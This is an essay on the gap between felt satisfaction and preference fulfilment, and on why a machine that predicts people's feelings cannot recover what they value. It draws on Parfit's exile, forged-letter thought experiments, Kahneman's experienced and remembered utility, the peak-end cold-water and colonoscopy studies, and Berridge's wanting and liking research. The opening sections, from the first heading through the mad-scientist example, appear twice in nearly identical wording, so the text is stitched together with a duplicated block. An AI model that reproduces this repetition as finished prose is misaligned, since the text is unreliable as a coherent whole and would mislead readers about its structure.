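# Predicted felt satisfaction and preferences about the state of the world

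## Feeling satisfied and getting what one wants

People feel pleased or displeased with how things go for them, and they also have preferences about how the world is. The two usually agree, since someone who gets what they want tends to be glad. They can differ because feelings depend on what reaches a person's mind, and people can have preferences about things they will never perceive. Philosophers have long argued over whether feeling satisfied or getting what one wants makes a life go well. The question also matters for building machines that identify what people value, since one approach would be to have the machine predict what people would feel good about.

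A parent whose grown child lives in a distant country wants the child to be well. In world A, the child is well and writes home every month. In world B, the child is too ill to write, and somebody forges letters that match the ones in A word for word. The parent never learns the truth, and so feels exactly the same in both worlds for life. Asked beforehand which world should be real, the parent picks A without hesitating. This is a preference about the state of the world because it concerns how the child is, not how things seem or feel to the parent.

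The nearest published case comes from Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines an exile who can never learn how his children fare. In one version an avalanche kills a child; in another the children's lives go badly, partly because of mistakes the exile made in raising them. Neither outcome changes anything in his conscious life. Parfit thinks that, on a theory of well-being that counts only desires about one's own life, the failure as a parent is bad for the exile but the avalanche is not. In both versions, though, the exile wanted his children to live and do well, and they did not. A machine meant to find out what people value needs to account for what he wanted, whether or not the outcome was bad for him.

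### Two senses of "satisfaction"

"Satisfaction" can mean either a feeling or the fulfilment of a preference. Felt satisfaction is a pleasant or contented state of mind, whatever caused it. A preference is fulfilled when what the person prefers is actually the case, whether or not the person knows it or feels anything. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* presents this account of fulfilment as standard among philosophers who think that well-being consists in getting what one wants. Their theory is also called "desire satisfactionism", and economists who write of "preference satisfaction" generally mean fulfilment too.

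The parent and child can supply all four combinations.

| | The parent feels content | The parent does not feel content |
|---|---|---|
| **The child is well** | Fulfilled and felt: real letters arrive (world A) | Fulfilled but unknown: the post loses the letters and the parent fears the worst |
| **The child is ill** | Felt but false: forged letters arrive (world B) | Neither: a true letter brings the bad news |

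In *Knowing What's Good for You*, Fletcher describes one woman who feels satisfied without getting what she wants and another who gets what she wants without feeling satisfied. Delphine believes that she has a loving husband and good friends, but they are all undercover police officers who care nothing for her. Hillary, a research scientist, wants her football team to win the league, her papers to influence her peers and her self-published fiction to find readers. All of this happens while she is on an expedition with no outside news, and she is miserable because she had good reason to think it unlikely. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good for us, say that Delphine is doing well and Hillary badly. Desire theorists say the reverse. Both sides can agree on how each woman feels and whether she got what she wanted.

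Some desire theorists are uneasy about Hillary's case. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* proposes that a fulfilled desire benefits a person only when she is also aware of what she desired. This adds a condition for benefit but doesn't change the definition of fulfilment, so Hillary's desire is still fulfilled by her team winning the league.

People can fail to feel satisfied even when they know they have got what they wanted. The legal philosopher Feinberg remarks in a footnote to *Harm and Self-Interest* that the pleasant state of mind called satisfaction does not come automatically when people get what they desire. The parent, for example, might read a genuine letter and feel flat.

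### Why a better predictor does not help

Some notation makes the problem with the forged letters precise. Let w be a fully described world, e(w) the person's whole experience in that world, and S(w) the felt satisfaction in that experience. Since felt satisfaction depends only on the experience, S(w) = f(e(w)) for some function f. Let U(w) rank worlds by the person's preferences, with higher numbers for worlds the person prefers.

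The forger's skill gives e(A) = e(B). It follows that f(e(A)) = f(e(B)), so S(A) = S(B). But U(A) > U(B). Now suppose that some rule g, as intricate as one likes, recovers the preference ranking from felt satisfaction, so that U(w) = g(S(w)) for every world. Then

U(A) = g(S(A)) = g(S(B)) = U(B),

which contradicts U(A) > U(B). No such rule exists. Put e in place of S and the same argument goes through, so a machine that predicted every detail of the parent's inner life, and not merely how pleasant it was, would do no better.

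Even a perfect predictor of S returns the same number for A and B, because S is the same in both. More data and larger models improve the estimate of S, but they don't reveal the difference between A and B. To find that difference, the machine has to use information about something besides the parent's experience, such as the child.

The argument assumes that the person prefers one world to another in at least one case where the two feel the same from inside. Someone who cared only about his own feelings would have no such preference, and a good predictor of S could recover his U. (Whether the parent's preference is ultimately about feelings is a separate dispute.) S can still be useful evidence, because where forgers are rare, contented parents mostly have healthy children.

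Felt satisfaction can also rank two outcomes in the opposite order from a person's preferences, which is worse than ranking them equally. *Desire Fulfillment* (2004), a post on a philosophy blog, repeats a thought experiment in which a mad scientist has kidnapped you and your family. He offers to keep your family safe while making you believe he has tortured and killed them, or to torture and kill them while making you believe they are safe. Either way, he erases your memory of the bargain. S is higher in the world where the family dies, but according to the post most people choose the world where the family lives, so U ranks the two worlds in the opposite order. The post cites no survey and relies on readers having the same reaction. My guess is that most do.

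## Feeling satisfied and getting what one wants

People feel pleased or displeased with how things go for them, and they also have preferences about how the world is. The two usually agree, since someone who gets what they want tends to be glad. They can differ because a feeling depends on what reaches a person's mind, while a preference can concern things the person will never perceive. Philosophers have long argued over which of the two makes a life go well. The question also matters in practice, because one way to build a machine that works out what people value would be to have it predict what they would feel good about.

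Suppose a parent wants their grown child, who lives in a distant country, to be well. In world A the child is well and writes home every month. In world B the child is too ill to write, and somebody forges letters that match the ones in A word for word. The parent in B never learns the truth, so the parent feels exactly the same in both worlds, for life. Asked beforehand which world should be real, the parent picks A without hesitating. This is a preference about the state of the world, because it is about how the child is doing, whatever the parent may come to believe or feel.

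The nearest published case is in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines an exile who can never learn how his children fare. In one version, an avalanche kills a child. In another, the children's lives go badly, partly because of mistakes the exile made in raising them. Neither changes anything in his conscious life. Parfit asks what is good or bad for the exile. He thinks that, on a theory that counts only desires about one's own life, the avalanche is not bad for the exile but his failure as a parent is. In both versions, though, the exile wanted his children to live and do well, and he did not get what he wanted. A machine meant to find out what people value needs to identify what he wanted, whether or not the outcome was bad for him.

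### Two senses of "satisfaction"

The word "satisfaction" can refer to a feeling or to the fulfilment of a preference. Felt satisfaction is a pleasant or contented state of mind, whatever caused it. A preference is fulfilled when what the person prefers is actually the case, whether or not the person knows it or feels anything. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* gives this as the standard account of fulfilment among philosophers who think that well-being consists in getting what one wants. Their theory is also called "desire satisfactionism", and economists who write of "preference satisfaction" generally mean fulfilment too.

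The parent and child can supply all four combinations.

| | The parent feels content | The parent does not feel content |
|---|---|---|
| The child is well | Fulfilled and felt: real letters arrive (world A) | Fulfilled but unknown: the post loses the letters and the parent fears the worst |
| The child is ill | Felt but false: forged letters arrive (world B) | Neither: a true letter brings the bad news |

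In *Knowing What's Good for You*, Fletcher describes one woman who feels satisfied without getting what she wants and another who gets what she wants without feeling satisfied. Delphine believes that she has a loving husband and good friends, but they are all undercover police officers who care nothing for her. Hillary, a research scientist, wants her football team to win the league, her papers to influence her peers and her self-published fiction to find readers. All of this happens while she is on an expedition with no news from outside, and she is very unhappy because she had good reason to think it unlikely. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good for us, will say that Delphine is doing well and Hillary badly, while desire theorists will say the reverse. The two sides can still agree about what each woman feels and whether she got what she wanted.

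Some desire theorists are uneasy about cases like Hillary's. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* proposes that a fulfilled desire benefits a person only when she is also aware of the thing she desired. This adds a condition on benefit without changing the definition of fulfilment, so Hillary's desire is still fulfilled because her team has won the league.

People can fail to feel satisfied even when they know they have got what they wanted. The legal philosopher Feinberg remarks in a footnote to *Harm and Self-Interest* that the pleasant state of mind called satisfaction does not come automatically when people get what they desire. The parent, for example, might read a genuine letter and feel flat.

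### Why a better predictor does not help

We can state the problem with the forged letters exactly using some notation. Let w be a fully described world, e(w) the person's whole experience in that world, and S(w) the felt satisfaction in that experience. Since felt satisfaction depends only on the experience, S(w) = f(e(w)) for some function f. Let U(w) rank worlds by the person's preferences, with higher numbers for preferred worlds.

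The forger's skill gives e(A) = e(B). It follows that f(e(A)) = f(e(B)), so S(A) = S(B). But U(A) > U(B). Now suppose that some rule g, as intricate as one likes, recovers the preference ranking from felt satisfaction, so that U(w) = g(S(w)) for every world. Then

U(A) = g(S(A)) = g(S(B)) = U(B),

which contradicts U(A) > U(B). No such rule exists. Put e in place of S and the same argument goes through, so a machine that predicted every detail of the parent's inner life, and not merely how pleasant it was, would do no better.

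Even a perfect predictor of S would return the same number for A and B, because S is the same for both, so prediction error isn't the cause. More data and larger models bring the estimate closer to S, but they can't reveal a difference that S doesn't include. To find that difference, the machine needs information about something besides the parent's experience, such as the child.

The argument works only if the person ranks at least one pair of worlds differently even though the two feel the same from inside. Someone who cared only about his own feelings would have no such pair, so a good predictor of S could recover his U. (Whether the parent's preference is ultimately about feelings is a separate dispute.) S can still be useful evidence, because where forgers are rare, most contented parents have healthy children.

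Felt satisfaction can also rank two outcomes in the opposite order from a person's preferences, which is worse than ranking them equally. *Desire Fulfillment* (2004), a post on a philosophy blog, repeats a thought experiment in which a mad scientist has kidnapped you and your family. He offers to keep your family safe while making you believe that he has tortured and killed them, or to torture and kill them while making you believe that they are safe. Either way, he erases your memory of the bargain. S is higher in the world where your family dies, but according to the post, most people choose the world where their family lives, so U is higher there. The post cites no survey and relies on readers having the same reaction.

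### Three things a machine might predict

A satisfaction predictor is a system that estimates what a person would feel about an outcome and ranks outcomes by that estimate. "Feel about" is ambiguous here. The system might estimate what the person would feel while living in the outcome, knowing only what they would know there. This is S, which ranks A and B equally. Or the system might estimate what the person feels now when somebody describes the outcome to them, including facts they would not know while living in it. The parent is horrified when told about world B, including the forgery. The proof above does not apply to this feeling, because it is a response to the description, and the descriptions of A and B differ.

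A machine could also predict choices instead of feelings, but it matters which choices. Inside world B, the parent answers the forged letters and boasts to the neighbours about the child, exactly as in world A, because nothing that reaches the parent is different. A machine that watched only this behaviour would miss the difference between the worlds, as would one that measured contentment. The informative choice is the one between A and B, made by someone who knows what each contains. Even then, a choice can rest on a false belief. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can.

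Economists and psychologists have used the word "utility" for several of these quantities, and many disputes about whether people "really" care only for their feelings are disputes about which of the three is meant. There is an example in the comments under *Desire Fulfillment*. A reader called "consciousrobot" objected that nobody facing the mad scientist can truly believe in the memory wipe, so people pick whatever would hurt least if they did remember. He wrote that he would choose the torture if he could be certain of forgetting it. The blogger answered that everyone knows what forgetting is, and offered a case without science fiction. An artist can believe that the work will never find admirers when in fact it will become famous after the artist's death, or can believe in posthumous fame that never comes. The blogger said that many people prefer the real fame.

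That deals with the memory wipe, but not with everything behind the objection. The artist who chooses real fame presumably also likes the thought of it more when choosing. Such cases suggest that people don't always choose the life that would feel most satisfying to live. They are much weaker evidence that people choose against how they feel when considering the options, so a defender of feelings can fall back on the claim that choices follow those feelings.

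The two feelings can conflict without any deception. Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* describes a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, together with a pill that will gradually make you want all of them and stop missing your old life. You would never see your present friends or family again. Heathwood asks whether the desires you would have in the new life or the ones you have today should settle how good that life is. The same conflict arises for feelings. A predictor of your satisfaction while living the new life would favor the pill if it worked well enough, but a predictor of your feeling on considering the offer would probably favor refusing.

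The view from outside may not always be the better one. Parfit supposes that he stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. He might never have regretted the party either. If being glad of a choice proved that it was the better one, each evening would be better than the other. Parfit instead asks how strongly he would favour each evening if he had it, which requires knowing what he would think during each.

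### Why use a machine at all

The parent can simply state a preference for A, but work on artificial intelligence gives a reason to want a computer to infer it. A capable AI system that acts on people's behalf needs some specification of what they want. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on how such a system might get one, argues that people are unlikely to produce a good specification by thinking hard and writing it down, because even small errors can lead to bad results. Machine learning, however, is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number. The proposal is therefore to use human behaviour to learn a utility function that captures what people care about.

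Behaviour reveals only a small part of what a person values. De Font-Reaulx treats a person's values as a function that assigns a number to every outcome the person cares about, including outcomes they have never thought of. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. A machine must therefore predict most of the function from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx defines the number as how the person would judge the outcome on encountering it. The forged letters show that much depends on what "encountering" means, because the parent living in B judges B to be fine.

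People also can't reliably fill the gaps by looking inward. A commenter on *Desire Fulfillment* imagines a lifelong Pepsi drinker who discovers in a taste test that he prefers Coke, and a businessman who grows less satisfied with every success until he gives up his wealth and becomes a hermit. Both examples are invented but plausible.

Feelings look attractive against this background because they happen in the person, at a definite time, and seem to run along a single scale from bad to good. De Font-Reaulx notes that prediction would be relatively easy if people valued things exactly in proportion to the pleasure and pain in them, but he doubts that they do. He lists fast cars, freedom of speech and the preservation of the tiger among the things people value with no obvious common denominator. Measuring feelings is also less direct than it looks, because, as a commenter on *What is ambitious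 value learning?* points out, anyone who looks inside the brain still has to decide how to interpret what is there.

Felt satisfaction would then serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Economists once used a proxy in the opposite direction. Heathwood recounts that A. C. Pigou, an early welfare economist, took welfare to consist of states of consciousness. He needed something he could measure, so he proposed to measure those states indirectly, through people's desires and the money they would pay. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and took welfare to consist of preference satisfaction itself, which Pigou had used as a proxy.

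The parent relies on a proxy too, namely the letters. De Font-Reaulx has a formula that shows what is wrong with forging them. The value of an outcome o, on his account, is its intrinsic value plus its impact on other things the person cares about. For one such thing x, and writing "not-x" for its absence, the impact is

[V(x)P(x | o) + V(not-x)P(not-x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not-o) + V(not-x)P(not-x | not-o)],

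where V is value and P is the person's subjective probability. Let o be the arrival of a letter and x the child's being well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parent values the child's being well at 10 and the child's being ill at 0, and thinks the child 90 per cent likely to be well if a letter comes and 50 per cent likely if none does. The impact is 9 − 5 = 4. But de Font-Reaulx adds that the formula should really treat o as something an intervention brings about, which means that o may not alter the probability of its own causes. The child's health is a cause of the letters. Once somebody simply makes a letter arrive, the probability that the child is well is the same in both brackets, and the impact falls from 4 to zero. All that remains is whatever the parent enjoys in the reading.

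## Experienced utility and decision utility

When Jeremy Bentham wrote about utility in 1789, he meant pleasure and pain. Economists used the word the same way through the nineteenth century, then gradually came to use it for the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. They made the change because they thought that nobody could observe another person's pleasure, and that there was no need to, since a rational person who wants pleasure will choose whatever brings the most of it. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) disputed both claims. They call Bentham's quantity experienced utility and the modern one decision utility, and illustrate the difference with an example involving two toasters and a man with severe amnesia.

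The toaster on the right works normally. The one on the left shocks the man whenever he takes out the toast, and he gasps and pulls back his hand. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities. Anyone who studied only his choices would conclude that the shock didn't matter to him. The forged letters were the opposite case, where a record of feelings doesn't show what an informed choice would reveal.

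People feel pleasure and pain moment by moment, but they choose between things that last, such as a holiday or an operation. Kahneman and colleagues therefore distinguish several kinds of utility. Instant utility is how good or bad a single moment feels, and researchers can estimate it from what people report at the time or from physical signs such as facial expressions. Total utility combines the instant utilities of a whole episode. Remembered utility is how the person judges the episode afterwards. Predicted utility is a belief about the experienced utility of an outcome. One person can hold such a belief about another's experience, so a satisfaction predictor that estimates how an outcome would feel to live through produces a predicted utility.

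### Adding up moments

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that would register a person's pleasure continuously and trace it as a curve. The person's happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line. Kahneman and colleagues worked out what one has to assume for something like this area to be the right measure. They use three axioms:

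1. Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged.
2. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers total utility.
3. Swapping one part of an experience for a part with higher total utility raises the total utility of the whole.

Write u(t) for instant utility at time t, with zero for a neutral moment. Given a technical condition about continuity, the axioms hold exactly when there is some function v, which never decreases and has v(0) = 0, such that total utility ranks episodes by

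∫ v(u(t)) dt.

The function v is needed because a rating scale may only rank moments by how pleasant they are. A moment rated 6 is more pleasant than one rated 3, but it may not be twice as pleasant, so v converts the ratings into amounts that we can add. If differences between ratings are already meaningful, we can replace the third axiom with the requirement that raising the ratings in two episodes by the same constant, for equal lengths of time, never changes which episode has the higher total. We can then integrate the ratings directly, without v.

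Suppose a woman hears a concert for one hour at +6 and then spends eight hours on an uncomfortable train at −1. If v leaves the ratings as they are, the total is 1 × 6 + 8 × (−1) = −2, so the night was slightly worse than nine neutral hours. If a moment rated 6 is instead worth 10, and a moment rated −1 is still worth −1, the total is 10 − 8 = +2, so the night was better than nine neutral hours. The three axioms permit either answer, so even the sign of the total can depend on how somebody calibrates the scale.

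The argument depends mostly on the third axiom, which makes episodes separable. This means that whether one stretch of time is better than another doesn't depend on what comes before or after them. If a different concert would have had a higher total utility, going to it would have improved the night, however bad the train was. The axiom also implies that order doesn't matter. If the train came first and the concert last, and every moment felt as it did before, the total would be the same.

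People do seem to care about what comes before and after. After a morning of tennis, someone might prefer a book to a strenuous walk, while a morning at the computer might make the walk more attractive. The paper's reply is that its axiom applies to feelings, not to activities. The tennis player's tiredness already lowers the instant utility of the walk, so it needn't be counted again. That seems right about tennis, but it won't satisfy someone who wants, for its own sake, a life that improves as it goes on, because two lives made of the same moments in opposite orders have the same total utility.

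### What people remember

People don't seem to compute anything like this integral when they look back. In the experiments that Kahneman and colleagues review, people judged an episode mostly by its most intense moment and by how it felt near the end. The peak-end rule predicts their judgment by averaging those two values. The length of the episode made little or no difference, a finding that Kahneman and colleagues call duration neglect.

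Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people sixteen short films without plots. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a short version of about 45 seconds and a long one of about two minutes, and each viewer saw half the films in the long version and the rest in the short one. Viewers moved a knob to report their feelings continuously as they watched, and afterwards they rated how much pleasure or discomfort each film had given them overall. The average of the peak and final knob readings correlated with these overall ratings at .77 for the pleasant films and .69 for the unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for that average, the correlations between the overall ratings and duration were .06 and −.02.

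Perhaps the viewers thought the question was about the most extreme moment. In another study, the researchers asked viewers to help choose clips for a videotape, and to pick the unpleasant ones so that future audiences would suffer as little as possible. A clip's length should matter a great deal for that purpose, but it had no effect on the rankings.

The same pattern appeared among patients at a Toronto hospital who were having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. Redelmeier and Kahneman asked them to report their discomfort every 60 seconds. The procedure took 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13 minutes. The peak-end average correlated at .67 with the patients' later ratings of the whole procedure, while its duration correlated at only .03. For 53 patients, an observer estimated the discomfort each minute instead, and the peak-end average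 of these estimates predicted the patients' own later ratings just as well (.71). The doctors' opinions about whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to the procedure's duration (.05).

These are correlations, but the peak-end rule can also be tested by experiment. It implies that adding discomfort to the end of a painful procedure should improve the memory of it, as long as the added part hurts less than what came before. Redelmeier and Kahneman tried this with 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination, without telling the patients why. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable. Kahneman and colleagues report a "highly significant" improvement in how those patients judged the procedure, though in a trial of this size even a modest improvement could be highly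 significant. The researchers had a practical aim, since patients who remember less pain may be more willing to return for another examination.

### Choosing more pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would choose to prolong a painful experience if the added part hurt less. Thirty-two male students at the University of California each put one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In a separate trial, they put the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C. Half the students had the short trial first. The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the two to repeat.

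Twenty-two of the 32 participants, or 69 per cent, chose the long trial. Anyone trying to minimise their pain would have chosen the short trial, because the long one contained all the same pain plus more.

The students who chose the long trial were mostly the ones who had felt the pain decline. Twenty-one students reported a drop of at least two points, on a scale from 0 to 14, during its last 30 seconds. Their average rating fell from 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of them chose the long trial. The other eleven felt little or no improvement, and five of them chose it. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without asking for continuous reports, 24 of 37 new participants (65 per cent) chose the long trial. The samples were small, and the original majority was significant only at the 5 per cent level. But Schreiber and Kahneman later got a similar result with noise. Their listeners tended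 to prefer 14 seconds of an unpleasant sound, ten at 78 decibels and then four at 66, to just the ten seconds at 78 decibels.

The paper concludes that choosing the long trial was a mistake, which the students made by asking themselves which memory they disliked less. They weren't looking for pain, since they all took their hands out as soon as they could. None described the last 30 seconds as pleasant, and the relief afterwards was stronger following the short trial. Most said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false. In other experiments, people who saw the two patterns of pain described side by side almost always picked the shorter one.

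The authors also say that most of the students knew which trial had been longer but didn't use the information. Only a bare majority, 17 of 32, knew this. Six thought the long trial was the shorter one, and nine noticed no difference. Still, the students' choices correlated at .80 with which trial they remembered as more uncomfortable and at only .16 with which they thought was longer, so a better memory for duration might not have changed their choices much.

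### How well the peak-end rule has held up

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), the most comprehensive test so far, combined 174 effect sizes from earlier research. The peak-end measure correlated at .58 with people's later evaluations (95 per cent confidence interval .49 to .66), and duration had essentially no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted those evaluations about as well as the peak and the end did.

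In a simplified version of the cold-water experiment, the pain stays at 8 for the first 60 seconds of each trial and then, in the long trial, falls steadily from 8 to 4 over another 30 seconds. The peak-end value is 8 for the short trial and (8 + 4)/2 = 6 for the long one. The plain average is 8 for the short trial and about 7.3 for the long one, so someone who judged by the average would also prefer the long trial, without giving the last moment any special weight. Both rules leave out duration, and the evidence that people ignore duration is stronger than the evidence that they use the peak and the end in particular.

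An earlier study helps separate the two rules. Varey and Kahneman showed people lists of discomfort ratings, supposedly made by someone else every five minutes. People judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. The averages are nearly equal (4.75 and 5), but the peak-end values are 6 and 8, so the result favours the peak-end rule. However, as Liersch and McKenzie (2009) point out, memory played no part there. The participants were judging numbers that described someone else's discomfort, and they may judge their own past differently.

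Most of the early experiments also used short episodes in which people sat or lay still while something happened to them. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, studied everyday life instead. They used four samples, in which 1,889 people made 131,575 reports of how they felt at the time. Peaks and ends again had a disproportionate influence on how people later judged the period. The size of this influence depended on whether the question was global or more specific, and on whether the researchers counted a single moment, a day or a week as the peak or the end. The bias therefore also occurs outside the laboratory, but changing the wording of a question may reduce it.

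### Which feeling should a machine predict?

If a designer tells a machine to recommend whichever cold-water trial a person will feel better about, the instruction has meanings that lead to opposite recommendations. The table uses the simplified pain levels from above, with pain as a negative number.

| What the machine predicts | Short trial | Long trial | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility, moment by moment | −480 | −660 | Short |
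| Remembered utility, by the peak-end rule | −8 | −6 | Long |
| Choice after living through both | 31 per cent choose it | 69 per cent choose it | Long |
| Choice between descriptions side by side | Almost everyone chooses it | Almost nobody chooses it | Short |

Greater accuracy would not settle which row to use, so the designer has to decide. Asking the person to forecast how each trial will feel doesn't avoid that decision, and people also make errors when they forecast feelings.

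The choice of training data may determine which kind of utility a machine learns, even if nobody has considered the question. Asking people once, at the end, how something was is much easier than interrupting them throughout, so a machine trained on ordinary ratings will mostly learn remembered utility. If it then optimised those ratings in a hospital, it might learn to leave the instrument in for an extra minute. Researchers can get closer to total utility by prompting people at intervals to record how they feel, which avoids the errors of memory. Kahneman and colleagues also suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. Multiplying the two answers would account for duration, although the average would still come from memory.

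Total utility is hard to dispute as the right target for half a minute of cold water, because it measures the pain that people actually go through. The colonoscopy is less clear, because a patient who has a slightly longer procedure but remembers it as less unpleasant might return for a later examination that finds a cancer. The extra minute would then be worth it by the standard of total utility, but only if we count the rest of the patient's life.

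### When experienced utility is the right standard

Kahneman and colleagues restrict their analysis to situations in which a "separate value judgment" makes experienced utility a relevant criterion, so they don't claim that people should always maximise it. They say that such situations exist but are far from being all of life. Their experiments can show that somebody chose an option with lower total utility, but calling this a mistake requires the further judgement that total utility is what mattered in that choice.

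They doubt one argument against paternalism, but they don't argue for paternalism. They think that the value of freedom and the danger of abused power are better reasons for leaving people alone than the one economists often give, which is that people know what is good for them. The amnesiac with the toasters plainly doesn't, and the cold-water experiment suggests that people with normal memories are more like him than we usually assume.

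Read (2024) asks in *Back to Kahneman* when anyone could make the separate value judgement with confidence. One condition he proposes is that the measurement must be comprehensive, covering everything a person feels at a given moment. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. If you ask a guest at a party how happy she is, she might tell you how much she is enjoying the party and leave out her worry about a medical test. Even a careful sum of such answers would not be her total utility.

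Read's other main condition is that an episode must be independent of the rest of the person's life, so that it could be added to any life without changing how anything else in that life feels. He can't think of an episode that meets this condition. People look forward to a party for days and remember it for years, and all of those feelings are part of its effect on their happiness. He says painful colonoscopies certainly fail the condition, since the memory of one he had as a doctoral student still makes him double up in fear.

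Memory therefore enters this argument both as a judgment of past experience and as an experience itself. Kahneman used to tell a story about a man who listened to a wonderful recording of a symphony that ended with a terrible screech. The man said the screech had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman replied that it had ruined only the memory, since nearly all of the listening had been a pleasure, and he distinguished an "experiencing self" from a "remembering self". But if the man winces whenever he remembers the recording, each wince also lowers his total utility, and a measurement that stops when the music stops will not include that loss. Read concludes that we may be able to apply the standard of experienced utility confidently only to entire lives, using instruments that do not yet exist.

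Read's conclusion is probably too strong for comparisons. We can say that the short cold-water trial was better without knowing everything that either trial did to a student's later life, as long as we believe that any difference in the later effects was too small to outweigh 30 seconds of pain. It is reasonable to believe this about holding a hand in a tub of water. Read's objection is much stronger for choices with larger consequences, such as a career or a marriage, because the later effects are most of what there is to measure.

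Read raises a further doubt that better instruments could not remove. According to legend, Vincent van Gogh struggled all his life to master his art and got no reward for it. His total utility might have been lower than that of someone with a pleasant, unremarkable life, but Read thinks van Gogh might have preferred his own life anyway. If so, van Gogh wanted something that even a complete record of his feelings would not show.

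### Kahneman's change of mind

Kahneman came to doubt that people want to maximise experienced utility. On Conversations with Tyler (November 2018), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why people don't spend more time with their friends, given his own finding that they greatly enjoy it. Kahneman answered that people don't try to maximise happiness in that sense. "They actually want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives," he said, and he gave this as one of his reasons for leaving happiness research. He had said much the same to Mandel, a journalist at *Haaretz*, in an interview that Conversable Economist's *Daniel Kahneman People Don't Want to Be Happy* (2019) quotes. There he described the satisfaction that people want as based on what they remember and the story they tell about their lives.

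His explanation was that moments pass and we keep only the memories. This makes it understandable that people plan for their memories, but it doesn't show that they are right to. The evidence about friends also has other possible explanations. People may see less of their friends than they would like because they have to work, or because they underestimate how much they would enjoy seeing them.

It is also unclear how far Kahneman changed his mind about what we should measure. According to a tribute in Economics Observatory's *Wellbeing policy what lessons from the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman*, he eventually came to regard life satisfaction as the best measure. In 2022, however, Kahneman himself said that he had given up on happiness as the solution without adopting people's evaluations of their lives in its place, and that the problem had left him baffled.

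Life satisfaction and remembered utility are both retrospective judgments, but remembered utility concerns only how something felt. A climber might remember an expedition as mostly cold and frightening and still be more satisfied with her life because she reached the summit. A machine that predicted life satisfaction would therefore capture some things that a machine adding up pleasant moments would miss, including many of the goals people set for themselves. But as with the forged letters, she would be just as satisfied if she had climbed a lower peak and mistaken it for the summit.

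## Wanting, liking and valuing

The students who chose the longer cold-water trial chose more pain because they remembered it as less painful. People whose memories are accurate can also choose what pleases them less, because the brain process that makes them pursue something is partly separate from the one that makes it pleasant to get. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, call the first process "wanting" and the second "liking". They present the evidence and answer their critics in a review, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024).

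Liking is the pleasure of a reward when it arrives. Wanting, also called incentive salience, is a pull that the brain attaches to rewards and to the cues that predict them. It makes the cue hard to ignore and draws the person towards it, usually in short bursts. It depends on the mesolimbic system, a set of pathways deep in the brain that use dopamine. Wanting is only one of the influences on choice that economists include in decision utility.

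In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018), Berridge puts words such as "wanting" in quotation marks when they refer to processes that can run without the person noticing. Without the quotation marks, wanting means having a goal based on beliefs about what an action will bring. Someone can want to renew a passport in this second sense without feeling any pull towards the passport office. Below, wanting means the pull, even without quotation marks.

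### How to measure a pull and a pleasure

Rats can't report how much they like a taste, so researchers put a sweet or bitter liquid straight into a rat's mouth and count its facial reactions. Sweet tastes make rats lick their lips, while bitter ones make them gape and shake their heads. Human babies, monkeys and apes react in similar ways. Because the rat doesn't have to do anything to get the liquid, the test can detect liking even in an animal with no motivation.

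Researchers infer wanting from what an animal does to get a reward. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* lists two standard tests. In one, a rat learns that a sound predicts sugar and, separately, that pressing a lever delivers sugar. The researchers then stop the sugar, play the sound and measure how much more the rat presses. The other test measures how strongly the cue itself attracts the animal. For example, some rats will nibble a metal lever that only signals food.

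An easy way to measure liking and wanting in people is to ask how pleasant something is and how much more of it they want. Researchers also record what people will pay and how strongly a drug cue draws their attention. These measures don't always match what people say. In one experiment that Berridge describes, researchers flashed happy faces at thirsty volunteers too briefly for them to notice. The volunteers' mood ratings didn't change, but they poured more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and offered more money for it than volunteers shown neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect.

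### Rats without dopamine

In the 1980s most neuroscientists, including Robinson and Berridge, thought that dopamine produced pleasure. If so, drugs that block dopamine should have made rats lick their lips less at a sweet taste, but the drugs had no such effect. Berridge and his colleagues then used a toxin to destroy nearly all of the relevant dopamine pathways. Some rats lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two of the main areas that receive it. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when sugar solution reached their mouths, they showed the same signs of pleasure as healthy rats.

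The rats' facial reactions, such as lip-licking, were evidently not just reflexes and still reflected how good a taste was to them. Training could still make them dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their positive reactions to another sweet taste.

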